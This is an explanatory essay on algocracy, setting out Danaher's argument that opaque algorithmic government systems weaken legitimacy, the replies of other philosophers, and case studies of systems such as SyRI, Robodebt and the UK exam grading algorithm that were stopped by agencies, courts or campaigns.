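# Resisting or accommodating algocracy: the practical and moral case for each

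## What algocracy is and what resisting or accommodating it means

Algocracy is a neutral term for government in which computer algorithms collect, organise and process the information behind public decisions, and so shape how people can make or contest them. Public agencies use such systems to identify likely tax evaders and predict which offenders will commit another crime. This becomes a political problem when the people affected cannot understand the reasons for a system's results or take part in the decision. A government can then resist algocracy by no longer using the system, or accommodate it by keeping the system and looking for another way to give people a say again.

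### Choosing whom to audit

A tax agency has far more returns than auditors, so it has to choose which ones to audit. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) uses this decision to illustrate three degrees of human involvement in an algorithm's work, a distinction he borrows from the debate about military drones.

With a human in the loop, the algorithm selects taxpayers to audit only when an official asks it to. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself. It finds patterns in financial data and issues recommendations, or even arrest warrants and court summonses, and officials then decide whether to carry them out. With the human out of the loop, the system does everything, and the taxpayer may not deal with a person until after the decision, if at all.

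The tax version of "on the loop" leaves the human more control than the military version. A drone with a human on the loop can fire unless somebody overrides it, whereas Danaher's tax summons is not sent until an official acts. If the human is too busy to look, the drone can still fire, but the summons waits.

Parts of this are already routine. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in August 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. These uses include helping to select organisations for audit. The increase is partly due to late recording, since 43 uses had begun before August 2022 but were added to the agency's internal list only in 2023 or later. Of the 126 uses, 77 were still in development. Cohn (2026) reported in *IRS's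 AI risk management needs to be improved* that by September 2026 the agency had hundreds of uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

### Markets, bureaucracies and algocracies

Danaher took the term from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who used it to explain how people in India could work online for corporations in the United States without a chain of supervisors across the continents to direct them. In *Global Labor*, Aneesh (2009) argued that the software itself organised the work. Aneesh distinguished three systems by their ruling principle: a market runs on prices, a bureaucracy on legal rules, and an algocracy on programming. An earlier paper by Aneesh, excerpted in P2P Foundation's *Post-Industrial Decline in Bureaucratic Hierarchies*, calls algocracy "the rule of algorithm" and describes software that structures the possible forms of work behaviour, a job that layers of managers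 used to do.

Danaher extends the idea from the workplace to the state. He calls a system of governance algocratic when algorithms collect and organize the data people typically use to make decisions, and help to process and share it. In doing so, the algorithms structure and constrain how officials deal with one another, with the data and with the public. The constraint can be subtle. For example, an auditor whose screen shows two hundred flagged returns will not open an unflagged one, even though no rule forbids it.

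Algocracy therefore comes in degrees and mixes with older forms of government. A tax office can remain a bureaucracy, bound by statute and staffed by civil servants, while an algorithm determines which taxpayers they deal with. Danaher writes about mundane systems that people set up on purpose, often for good reasons. His main concern is data mining, the search of very large datasets for patterns that explain past behaviour or predict future behaviour. The definition does not require computers to seize control of government and pursue their own interests, a possibility Danaher mentions but sets aside.

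### Hiddenness and opacity

People may object to algocratic systems for either of two reasons, and Danaher thinks one has drawn attention away from the other.

Hiddenness is the complaint that a system operates, or gathers its data, without the knowledge of those it affects. It concerns privacy and control over personal information, which the law can do a good deal to protect. In 2014, for instance, the European Court of Justice struck down a directive that had obliged telecoms operators to store data about their customers for up to two years. Opacity is the complaint that those affected cannot understand the reasons for the system's decisions. Data protection law addresses this in part. Danaher cites a 1995 European directive that gave people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. But control over personal data does not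 by itself let people understand a decision. A taxpayer may know that the agency runs an algorithm, and may have consented to its use of every item of data, and still not know why it selected her return.

A secret process can still be easy to explain. Evgeny Morozov's *The Real Privacy Problem* (MIT Technology Review, 2013) describes Italy's *redditometro*, or income meter, which compared receipts and spending patterns with declared income and flagged people who spent more than they claimed to earn. Such a tool could operate in complete secrecy, and its reason for flagging someone would still fit into one sentence. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, on whom both Morozov and Danaher draw, calls a process interpretable when someone can explain it in human language. A non-interpretable process may weigh thousands of variables at once, and a government that has to explain why it singled somebody out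 can then say only that the algorithm did so based on earlier cases.

The IRS offers examples of both hiddenness and opacity. GAO found that 65 of the 126 uses were either too sensitive for public reporting or research projects exempt from it. Even the agency's internal list omitted several AI-enabled tools that, officials said, contractors were supplying to help build criminal cases. Both findings are examples of hiddenness. GAO's remark that the inputs and operations of AI "are not always transparent" points towards opacity, which publishing a complete list would do little to reduce.

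Opacity also makes the three degrees of human involvement less informative. An official in the loop may have full power to reject a recommendation but be unable to judge whether it is sound.

### What makes a public decision legitimate

Danaher's objection to opacity rests on the idea of legitimacy, the property that a coercive public decision process must have to exercise authority over people rightfully. Legitimacy differs from public acceptance, since people may happily accept a process that has no right to bind them. In *Democratic Authority*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2007) further distinguishes legitimacy from authority. Authority is the state's moral power to create duties by command, while legitimacy is the moral permissibility of issuing and enforcing its commands, owing to the process that produced them. In the tax case, even a state with plenty of power lacks authority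 if its demand creates no duty to pay, and it acts illegitimately in jailing a person who refuses if doing so would be wrong.

Pure instrumentalists hold that a procedure is legitimate to the extent that it achieves its intended result, such as reducing crime, collecting revenue or improving welfare. Pure proceduralists doubt that anyone can identify the ideal result in advance, so they look to virtues that a procedure has whatever its results, such as letting those affected understand it and contribute to it. Mixed accounts count both results and procedural virtues. Danaher holds a mixed account and suspects that there may be no pure instrumentalists.

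His first reason is that each pure view permits something hardly anyone would accept. If only results counted, cruelty to witnesses would be justified whenever it made verdicts more accurate. A purely procedural view would rule out criticism of a process that plainly led to bad decisions, as long as it treated people with respect and let them take part. His second reason is that a procedure is hard to separate from its outcome. An instrumentalist could try to condemn the cruelty by counting the witness's later suffering as an outcome, but it is debatable whether that is allowed. Someone with a mixed view does not have to settle this, because the treatment of the witness matters whether it is classed as procedure or outcome.

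Estlund also reaches a mixed position, but for different reasons. He argues that fairness can't be the whole value of democracy, because a coin toss would then serve as well as an election. It would give everyone the same chance of influencing the result, which is no chance at all, and it would be much cheaper. People reject the coin toss because they expect voting to produce at least somewhat more intelligent decisions than chance. But a decision can be binding even when it is mistaken. A jailer, for example, may not release a convicted prisoner merely because he privately thinks the jury erred. Estlund thinks trials and elections have this authority because of the kind of procedure they are, and that tending to get things right is part of being that kind of procedure.

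Anyone who holds a mixed account, however, must be willing to accept worse results for better procedure, or the reverse, and the dispute over algocracy is about this kind of trade-off.

### Estlund on rule by those who know

If results count at all, an old argument against democracy is hard to avoid, and Danaher models his own on it. Its first premise is that some political outcomes are better than others, by standards that do not depend on how anyone reached them. Its second is that in any society some people know better than the rest which outcomes these are. The conclusion is that those people should hold authority, because decisions are more likely to be good, and so legitimate, if they have the only say or the main one. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), named this form of government epistocracy, from the Greek word for knowledge.

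Estlund accepts much of this. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better judges of them. In *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), he had already argued that denying the existence of political truth is too exotic and controversial a basis for the case against rule by experts. But he denies that knowing better gives someone the right to rule, and calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor, whose expertise nobody disputes, gets the right to operate mainly from the patient's consent. Most citizens have never consented to their government, so its power over them needs another kind of justification, and Estlund requires one that no reasonable point of view could reject. He discounts the objections of the crazy and the vicious, but not objections that are merely mistaken.

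Claims to superior wisdom fail this test. John Stuart Mill wanted to give extra votes to the educated, and Estlund is willing to grant that education helps people rule well. But the educated, as a group, might also have biases that cancel the benefit. Even if one corrected the group for race, class and gender, a citizen could still reasonably suspect another bias that nobody had thought to measure. The suspicion need not be right; as Estlund put it in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), it is enough that some reasonable citizens could have it.

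Danaher extends the idea of epistocracy from educated voters to algorithms with a broader notion taken from *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen's (2012) criticism of Estlund. On this notion, an arrangement is epistocratic if people prefer one set of decision-makers because it is supposed to know better. The favoured group need not be a permanent elite with superior minds. It might know better only about certain decisions, only for a short time, or only as a group, with no member who is especially wise. An agency that adopts an algorithm because it finds tax evaders more accurately than auditors do prefers it for the same reason.

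Danaher borrows only part of Estlund's case. He leaves aside the suspicion that a ruling elite may be biased and keeps the demand for a justification in terms people can comprehend. Experts can fail to meet this demand when they cannot fully explain what they know, and Danaher thinks algorithms are even more likely to fail.

### The threat of algocracy

His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

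1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if it allows people to participate in it and to comprehend it.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits the scope for both.
3. Reliance on such systems is therefore a threat to the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise needs a standard of comprehension, and Danaher's is moderate. Respect for citizens as moral equals requires that taxpayers can scrutinise and challenge the factors the system uses to identify likely evaders. Knowing only that it identifies them is not enough, but taxpayers need not master every detail. An explanation that only trained specialists can follow, which is what many machine-learning researchers mean by interpretability, would also fall short.

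Danaher illustrates the second premise with some large Amazon warehouses. Each item gets a barcode and goes wherever an algorithm finds free space, so unrelated products lie side by side, and workers must fill orders by following a route that the algorithm plots. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but no one could find a particular item unaided. Danaher fears that public decision-making will gradually change in the same way, from systems that are fairly easy to follow to ones that nobody can follow.

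Danaher accepts that it may be possible in principle to build systems that people can understand, but sees three obstacles. First, companies protect their code as a trade secret, and agencies keep theirs confidential so that people cannot game it. Second, machine-learning systems derive their own rules from data, and their programmers often cannot tell why a system produced a given output. Making these systems more interpretable seems to involve sacrifices elsewhere. Third, teams of programmers add each new algorithm to existing code, and the result that reaches the citizen depends on how all of that code interacts.

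One might reply that the people who commission and write the software hold the real power. Danaher concedes that this looks right at first, but it does little to ease the concern, since rule by programmers is a form of epistocracy and the systems may become too complex for their makers to understand too. Other critics dispute the link between opacity and legitimacy. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, for example, argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of rights and obligations.

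"Threat" is the right word in the conclusion because, on a mixed account of legitimacy, a loss of participation and comprehension counts against a procedure but does not by itself make it illegitimate. Better results or fairer treatment may count in its favour.

### Resistance and accommodation

Danaher uses "resistance" to mean blocking or dismantling algocratic systems. For example, a legislature would be resisting if it forbade its tax agency to select audits by algorithm and returned that work to human auditors.

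His example of a resister is Morozov, who urges citizens to politicise the debate about data and to "sabotage the system". By this Morozov means refusing to track one's own diet or movements, and perhaps joining information boycotts. He argues that institutions now depend so heavily on personal data that it is not clear they could carry on without it. Because the services are convenient and the results often good, people fail to notice how far the systems confine them. Morozov calls this "invisible barbed wire". At times, he writes, people should accept more risk and inefficiency to keep democracy alive. A boycott by citizens is very different from a ban by a legislature, but both aim to take away these systems' power over people.

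Accommodation means keeping the system and trying to preserve participation and comprehension by other means. The tax agency would keep using its algorithm, but might have to tell each taxpayer which factors led to the audit and have an official review the selection, with real power to cancel it. As Danaher notes, human review falls on the boundary between resistance and accommodation, because a strict enough review requirement would rule out any system that no human can follow.

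Danaher has two doubts about resistance. The first is that it may not be achievable across the whole range of public decisions, because the technologies that supply the data are everywhere and people who depend on a device every day stop thinking about what else it makes possible. The second doubt, which matters more to him, is moral. Algocratic systems can produce better results, and he again uses tax as his example. Revenue agencies lack staff, individual auditors miss connections between separate pools of financial data, and evaders keep money that would have paid for public services. The staff shortage has since worsened at the IRS, which by May 2026 had lost nearly a third of its audit staff and was planning to use more AI and fewer human auditors, as Money (2026) reported. Its research division also lost 63 employees who had worked on AI in the 2025 cuts. Danaher adds that algorithms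 might even be procedurally better in one respect, if their designers can keep out the implicit biases of human officials, though he does not assume they can. Someone who resists algocracy gives up these gains along with the opacity, so resistance may not be the morally preferable course.

Danaher is not much more hopeful about accommodation than about resistance. He examines four measures, from human review to the merging of people with machines, and doubts that any would be enough alone. He thinks the most promising course may be to combine a legal right of review with technologies that enhance human understanding, but he is unsure whether such technologies will arrive in time or reach everyone who needs them. He calls his conclusion "somewhat pessimistic" because governments may be about to create a system that severely limits people's part in public decisions, with no solution available.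 He allows that the gains may make this necessary, but says people need to be sure they can accept the trade-off.

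## Judging how far an opaque system weakens a decision's legitimacy

If opacity counts against a public decision without settling whether the decision is legitimate, anyone judging a real system has to find out how much its opacity matters. Taxpayers cannot tell how a decision was made if the tax agency hides a simple rule or cannot explain its own software, but an agency hiding a rule could quickly fix the problem by publishing it.

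### Secrecy, lack of skill and complexity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the inherent complexity of machine learning. Danaher admits that he had conflated them, and he considers how to remedy each in *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions.

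Secrecy is deliberate, so people can end it by changing the laws that protect trade secrets and confidential government code. Danaher thinks this is feasible, though he expects powerful interests to resist. Where disclosure would let people game a system, he suggests that auditors could inspect it on the public's behalf, much as regulators do with medicines. An expert's assurance that the rule is sound would have some value to the taxpayer, but she still could not challenge the rule herself.

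Publishing the code does not help someone who cannot read it. Danaher's remedies for lack of skill include teaching programming in schools and training journalists to translate technical matters for the public. The philosopher Bartek Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, is less hopeful, because most people have little reason to learn. One vote hardly ever changes a policy, so it can be rational not to study what the vote is about. He cites local governments that offered residents mapping software so that they could take part in city planning. Participation did not rise, probably because learning the software took more effort than residents expected it to be worth.

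Inherent complexity is the hardest source of opacity to cure. New laws and better schooling would not help when even specialists cannot follow a rule that a system has derived from billions of examples, each with thousands of properties. Danaher sees no cure except redesigning the system around a mechanism that people can follow, which he compares to bolting the barn door after the horse has left. An agency that has not yet bought a system is therefore in a much better position than an agency whose staff have relied on one for years.

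Assessors can also easily examine too little, because each new algorithm joins a chain of older ones. Suppose a tax agency scores returns with a short formula that anyone could read, but one of its inputs is a risk rating from a second program, which relies on a third to match records. Each program may be easy to understand alone, but which returns the agency selects will still depend on how the programs interact. Danaher allows that somebody might take such a system apart and understand all of it, though only with a great deal of time and labour. An assessment has to cover everything from the raw data to the letter the taxpayer receives.

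### What people need to be able to understand

Danaher's standard of comprehension requires that people can challenge the factors a system uses, so knowing what the system is for is not enough. A person can fully support catching tax evaders and still object if the system picks people by postcode.

In March 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced that an AI tool would search foreign students' social media accounts for support for terrorist groups, and that students with such posts would lose their visas. Within a month and a half there were reports of 1,400 revocations. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that the public could not judge the policy from its stated aim, and that technical disclosure would not have helped much. For example, a list of the phrases the tool weighted most heavily might include verses from the Quran, and readers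 would suspect bias without being able to confirm it. It would be more useful to know how officials defined a terrorist sympathiser, whose posts they used to train the tool, and how they weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser.

Pamuk lists five things that a government can justify: the result in one person's case, the rule behind it, the measure that the system optimises, how it learned to do so, and its effects across society. The last three depend on choices that people made, so officials can explain and defend them even when nobody can explain the rule. Pamuk calls this a system-level justification. Voters can debate it without training in statistics, but it might not explain why a particular student lost her visa.

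Counterfactual explanations, such as "with twice the income, you would have got the loan", fill part of this gap, and researchers can generate them without working out how the model reaches its decisions. Chomanski objects that a person still needs technical skill to judge whether the method that produced the explanation is reliable. That seems too strict, because people reasonably rely on many instruments they could not check themselves. Pamuk's objection is better. The applicant learns what to change to satisfy the system, but not whether the rule was a good one, so the explanation doesn't help her dispute it.

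### What follows when people cannot understand

Chomanski distinguishes a strong version of Danaher's first premise, that legitimacy requires participation and comprehension, from a weak one.

On the strong version, a government decision has no legitimacy if the people subject to it cannot comprehend it and take an informed part. A single incomprehensible step would make an audit illegitimate, however accurate the selection or mild the consequences. On the weak version, the lack of comprehension and informed participation is a prima facie reason to think legitimacy is diminished, which other considerations can outweigh. Chomanski finds the weak version more plausible and doubts that Danaher fully accepts the strong one. On the weak version, legitimacy is also a matter of degree, like comprehension, though the two need not change in proportion because other things affect legitimacy too.

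The two versions differ over who has to prove what. Under the strong version, an agency that cannot explain its system cannot justify using it. Under the weak version it still might, but it has to make the case, and its critics do not first have to show that the system has harmed anyone. The tax agency might have to show how much more evasion its algorithm catches than a simpler rule that auditors could explain, and why the difference justifies the opacity. Chomanski thinks a government's case gets weaker as the system becomes harder for people to understand and the consequences become more serious. So an unexplained audit of a large company might be justified even though an unexplained decision to take a child into care would not be.

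He uses a story to illustrate the difficulty of understanding. The charter of the city of Springfield requires the council to consult the public before any binding decision. The council advertises a meeting widely and bars nobody, but holds it in a remote place reachable only by helicopter. It then changes the law and claims to have obeyed the charter.

The council most obviously wrongs the poor, who cannot afford the flight. But Chomanski thinks it would be wrong even if everyone in Springfield had the same income, unless they could all easily pay, because taking part should not cost that much. The council might have an excuse, such as that the proposal concerned only a tax on helicopter owners or that no other place was safe, but it would need a very good one.

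An agency that publishes code only a trained programmer can read does much the same thing. Anyone may study the code, but many cannot afford the education needed to understand it. Most voters never expect to encounter the software that assesses the risk of child abuse or helps a court decide whom to detain before trial, so they have little reason to learn how it works. The families and defendants it affects do have a reason, but they often lack the time and money. Chomanski concludes that governments have at least a presumptive duty not to use such systems unless the people they are most likely to affect can understand the basis of the decisions.

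Governments could pay to teach these groups. A small informed group can decide a vote if everyone else's errors are random and cancel out. Chomanski doubts both that the teaching would work and that the errors would be random.

The helicopter analogy is inexact because the council could have met in the town hall, whereas there may be no way to simplify a particular model without making it less accurate. A poor family also doesn't have to learn programming if a caseworker or advocate can explain the system in plain words. The analogy works best as a criticism of an agency that releases its code and claims to have explained itself.

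Chomanski softens his position at the end. He observes that real voters know little about how any government decision is made, so they may not lose much under algocracy, and perhaps its results should decide the matter. He also uses a series of stories about a fallible queen and her adviser to argue that human officials are not very transparent either. But not knowing how a decision is made is different from being unable to find out. A parent who has never thought about child protection rules can look them up when a caseworker calls, or find a lawyer who knows them. If nobody can explain the system, she loses that option.

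### Whether opacity wrongs anyone by itself

Mikhail Volkov raises a more basic objection in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*. He argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only by leading to violations of rights and obligations. On this view, the tax agency's silence matters if, say, it prevents someone from appealing or conceals unequal treatment. Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense. A program has no obligations, so it cannot betray the public's trust as an official who conceals her reasons may. If Volkov is right, the usual standards of legitimacy apply less strongly to algorithms, and people who still think rule by algorithm is illegitimate need a new argument.

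A natural reply is that officials choose to use the algorithm, and officials have obligations. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) give this reply some support in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*. They hold that the requirements of legitimacy apply to anyone whose decisions about the design, deployment or use of a system substantively affect other people's interests, including firms and technical specialists as well as officials. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that estimates defendants' risk for the courts. Its maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over pretrial detention that had belonged to the state, and judges gained a new and more opaque way of deciding, so both the company and the judges have something to justify. Pamuk likewise thinks that the officials who procure and use a system must justify it, and that its designers may have to answer for certain choices.

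The reply works for the systems that governments use today. A summons comes from the tax agency, whatever software chose the recipient. If the agency owes the taxpayer reasons, it still owes them after buying a tool that makes them impossible to give, and buying the tool may itself be the violation. The difficulty is practical, because Pamuk notes that officials often do not understand the systems they use and depend on outside developers, often the ones who designed them, to explain them. When several parties are responsible, each can send the taxpayer to another.

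The reply becomes weaker as officials take less part in decisions. Volkov asks about a political system in which an algorithmic system oversees governance. Under that arrangement, the last relevant human decision might be one a legislature made decades ago. Somebody could presumably still switch the algorithmic system off, and would bear some responsibility for leaving it on, but it is much harder to argue that this person owes every citizen an explanation of every decision.

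Danaher could also reject Volkov's first step. If respecting people as equals already requires giving them reasons they can examine, a government that withholds those reasons wrongs them directly, even if it commits no further violation. Volkov's objection is still useful in assessing a system because it forces critics to be specific. An agency can dismiss a general complaint that its software is opaque more easily than a complaint from a taxpayer who cannot appeal because nobody will tell her the grounds for its decision.

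### Who authorised the power

Even if everyone understood a system, the wrong people might control it. Stone and Mittelstadt think writers on automated decisions often overlook this because they confuse legitimacy with something else.

Public acceptance does not show that an agency's power is rightful, though it is sometimes confused with legitimacy. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron all had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Automated systems are particularly easy to misjudge because people stop questioning what they use every day, computer decisions look objective, and much of the software is proprietary. Public opinion is still worth measuring because it can push an agency to behave better.

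Others confuse legitimacy with accuracy, fairness, expertise or efficiency. Stone and Mittelstadt borrow a distinction from the philosopher Seth Lazar between who holds a power, how they use it, and what they use it for. A woman who invests better than her friend, cares about him, and would manage his money honestly still has no right to take over his accounts. Similarly, an algorithm's accuracy may show that an agency is using its power well, but not why the agency, or its supplier, should have that power. Estlund's question to the expert, "what makes you boss?", applies to both the agency and the supplier.

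Stone and Mittelstadt disagree with Danaher's mixed account, on which good results add to a procedure's legitimacy. They think results can at most justify the use of a power that remains illegitimate, as when the apartheid government of South Africa enforced laws against murder. A legislator does not have to settle this dispute, since on either account a government can have a legitimacy problem even if its audit algorithm is excellent.

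Automating a decision requires new authority when it gives power to someone new, such as a contractor whose engineers decide what makes a tax return suspicious, or when it substantially changes the power an agency already had. An insurer that already has the legal power to set premiums may not need more authority to set them by computer.

Consent might legitimate some of these new powers, but only if it is informed and voluntary, and a taxpayer's consent is hardly voluntary when she cannot take her return to a different agency. Public reason, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, requires that power follow constitutional principles that no reasonable person would reject. This standard works better for basic rights than for details. It cannot settle how a court should weigh the wrongful detention of a harmless defendant against the release of a dangerous one, because reasonable people disagree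 about that.

Stone and Mittelstadt have more hope for democratic authorisation, which gives citizens equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. In the journal version of their paper, *Legitimate power, illegitimate automation* (2025), they call it "more promising and broadly applicable" than the alternatives. In the 2024 version, they argue that citizens need not vote on every system because they can elect representatives on clear policies and contest what those representatives do. Legislators can also set limits without technical expertise. A legislature that licenses insurers sets rules on capital and discrimination without setting anyone's premium, and it could limit audit algorithms in the same way, leaving the technical choices to experts. The hardest objection is that richer citizens have more influence in every real democracy. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that an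 imperfect process can still confer some legitimacy, though a bad enough one confers none.

The algorithm that the British government used to grade students during the Covid-19 pandemic is an awkward case for this view. With A-level exams cancelled, it predicted students' grades from their school's past results and their rank within the school. Pamuk points out that the education secretary had authorised the algorithm, and that it followed rules and did not violate discrimination law. Yet almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools were marked down the most. The government explained that it wanted to limit grade inflation and preserve past averages, which let people trace the unfairness to particular choices. After protests, the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned.

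A better mandate would not have answered the students, because they were complaining about how the government had used its power. A defender of democratic authorisation could fairly say that a minister's approval is a weak form of it, and that public anger shows a lack of acceptance, not a lack of legitimacy. But authorisation also depends on understanding, because legislators cannot set sensible limits on a system that nobody has managed to explain to them.

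### Questions to answer first

Before asking whether to stop a system or keep it, a decision-maker should have answers to five questions.

1. Why can people not understand it? An agency has misjudged this if its remedy suits a different problem, for instance if it publishes the code of a model that its own engineers cannot interpret. It is also a bad sign if reviewers looked only at the newest program in the chain.
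2. What would it cost the people most at risk of a bad decision to understand one? An answer about what a competent programmer could find out is no answer. Somebody should have tried the explanation on people who depend on the system.
3. Which rights or obligations does the opacity put at risk, and who is responsible for them? Officials who refer this to the supplier, while the supplier refers it back, have not answered it.
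4. Who authorised the power, and what did they know about the system at the time? Accuracy figures and opinion polls do not answer this, and a purchasing contract on its own is weak evidence.
5. What justifies the opacity that remains? A government that tells critics to prove harm first has put the burden of proof on the wrong side. A flat verdict of "legitimate" or "illegitimate" is suspect too, because it usually means that nobody has asked how much legitimacy the decision loses or what people get in return.

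## Stopping a system: routes, time, cost and what follows

Danaher doubts that resistance can succeed across all public decisions, but governments have stopped many individual systems. An agency may drop a system by choice, a court may strike it down, or a legislature or city council may ban it. These routes differ greatly in speed and cost. None of them guarantees that a better process will follow, or that people harmed by the old one will get anything back.

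### What stopped 61 systems

The Data Justice Lab, a research group, found 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022, *Automating Public Services*). Between February and September 2020, the researchers asked experts and campaigners for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They then studied 12 of the systems in depth and interviewed 23 people.

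Of the systems, 32 were for policing and law, and another 12 were for detecting welfare and benefits fraud. Public bodies dropped 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Some of these may not have been fully pre-emptive, since the police may already have tried the technology through an outside company.

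The researchers also recorded what had influenced each decision. A system can count under several factors.

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Civil society criticism or protest | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
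| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Supplier's decision to withdraw the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

Officials expressed doubts about a system's effectiveness more than twice as often as concerns about privacy or fairness. A campaigner who objects mainly to opacity would therefore do well to ask for evidence that the system works too. The figures do not prove that officials care little about fairness, because an agency may find it easier to admit that a tool performed badly than that it treated people wrongly.

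In nine of the 19 cases labelled "legal action", a city council passed a ban. About ten were lawsuits or formal complaints, so the label is misleading for anyone thinking of suing.

Of the 31 systems that agencies stopped after putting them into use, 17 had attracted critical media coverage and 18 ended as a result of a government review or legal challenge. Even with this outside pressure, stopping a system could take years. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud and Australia's Robodebt both wrongly accused thousands of people and kept running long after critics had exposed the problem. The German state of Baden-Württemberg dropped PRECOBS, a program that predicts burglaries and other crimes, much more easily. The state invited outside researchers to review the program during a trial and decided against adopting it, partly because of what they found.

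### How campaigns succeed or stall

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) compared successful and unsuccessful campaigns against particular algorithms. They reconstructed 40 campaigns from news reports, court papers and other public documents, covering government systems, commercial chatbots and hiring tools, among others. In 24 cases the owner, meaning the organisation with the power to stop the system, had abandoned it by the time the researchers wrote.

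They divide a campaign into six phases. In the first, discovery, the public learns that a system exists or may do harm. Pittsburgh, for example, had experimented with predictive policing for over a year before a report revealed it. In the second, diagnosis, critics collect evidence. When Missouri proposed an algorithm for allocating home care, legal aid groups and researchers had nurses complete the new assessment for 1,200 patients to estimate its effects before the state used it.

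The next phase is dissemination, in which critics spread what they have found. Dialogue with the owner follows, and may take place in court, in the press or online. Some owners ignored their critics for months or tried to discredit them. The next phase is a decision to repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it. Many owners tried repair first. The last phase is death, when the owner moves to another process and people seek redress for past harm. Campaigns often repeat phases or change their order.

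Johnson and colleagues also identify seven factors that affected whether a system fell and how quickly:

1. Whether the people affected use the system themselves. Owners abandoned consumer products sooner than systems that organisations applied to people who might not know about them.
2. What the owner says the system is for. Critics could challenge a stated aim, such as cutting Medicaid spending, more easily than a vague one.
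3. How much else depends on it. An organisation can simply switch off a chatbot, but an agency that loses its formula for allocating care must find another way to allocate care.
4. Whether the owner tells the public, and how early. Missouri announced its plans before using the home-care algorithm, and dropped it before it could harm anyone.
5. Whether outsiders can test it. Independent audits were among the critics' best weapons, but nobody outside an agency can run a program that only its caseworkers can open.
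6. How visible the criticism is. Press coverage or a widely shared post often got a response from owners who had ignored private complaints.
7. What regulators and lawmakers are willing to do, and whether anyone is liable for the harm.

An agency can control the third factor most easily. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to plan and budget for a fallback process in case they have to abandon the algorithm. An agency can cope with losing a court case if it has kept its trained assessors, but dismissing them gives it a strong reason to keep defending a system it no longer believes in.

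These factors are patterns in case histories, and the researchers did not test them statistically. The figure of 24 out of 40 also does not mean that 60% of campaigns succeed. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with enough public documents to reconstruct the events, and stopped adding cases when they were learning nothing new. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it, so the predictive policing program PredPol was included even though other police departments kept it. Redden and colleagues looked only for systems that somebody had stopped, so they have no failed campaigns to compare. Both methods favour public controversies and are likely to miss tools that agencies quietly stop using and complaints that never reach a newspaper. They may also make journalists look more influential than they are, because the researchers found many of their cases in the news.

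### When the owner decides

Owners chose to end most of the 24 abandoned systems in Johnson and colleagues' set. This is usually the quickest way to stop a system. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment. It decided to halt the pilot two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about a similar tool. Between the story and the decision, a US senator asked the department about racial bias.

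Britain abandoned its algorithmic exam grades even faster in 2020. Students received their A-level results on 13 August, and the government withdrew them on 17 August after protests. Exam boards replaced them with grades based on teachers' assessments. The students had advantages that people in other cases lacked. They all got the bad news on the same morning, could compare it with what their teachers had expected, and could gather in the street. A replacement was also available, because schools had already submitted the teachers' assessments. However, the new grades lacked the standardisation between schools that the government had wanted from the algorithm.

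Such decisions are not always fully voluntary, since owners often act to escape a lawsuit or a scandal. The decisions are quick, but few owners explained publicly why they had given up a system, and an agency that has admitted no fault and set no precedent can more easily try something similar later.

### When a court decides

Plaintiffs can force a system's owner to stop using it, but all the court and regulatory cases that Johnson and colleagues studied took much longer than voluntary decisions, often several years. Judges also tend to rule on how a government introduced or ran a system, so the government may be free to bring the system back after correcting the fault.

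The Dutch government used SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, to look for welfare, tax and labour fraud. It linked files from several public bodies, gave points for warning signs and flagged people whose score passed a threshold. An analysis unit then checked the results and decided whom to report for possible investigation. Officials used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and did not tell people that they had been reported.

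A coalition of civil society groups sued in March 2018, and a trade union confederation joined them. The Hague District Court gave its judgment on 5 February 2020 (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and did not require the government to prove in advance that SyRI worked. They objected that the government had not revealed, even to them, the full list of warning signs or how it had validated the model. As a result, nobody could check whether the model discriminated, and people it flagged could hardly defend themselves. No independent body had to review beforehand whether a project needed so much data. The court based its ruling on the right to private life, but much of its reasoning is close to Danaher's objection to opacity.

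The judges declared the provisions on SyRI non-binding. They left in place a broader law that lets agencies share data to fight fraud, and said that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. They also refused to order the government to disclose its models or destroy the data it had collected. They awarded the claimants €3,250.51 in costs, but calculated the lawyers' share from a standard rate, so the award is a poor guide to what the claimants spent. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, and several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 because of the lawsuit.

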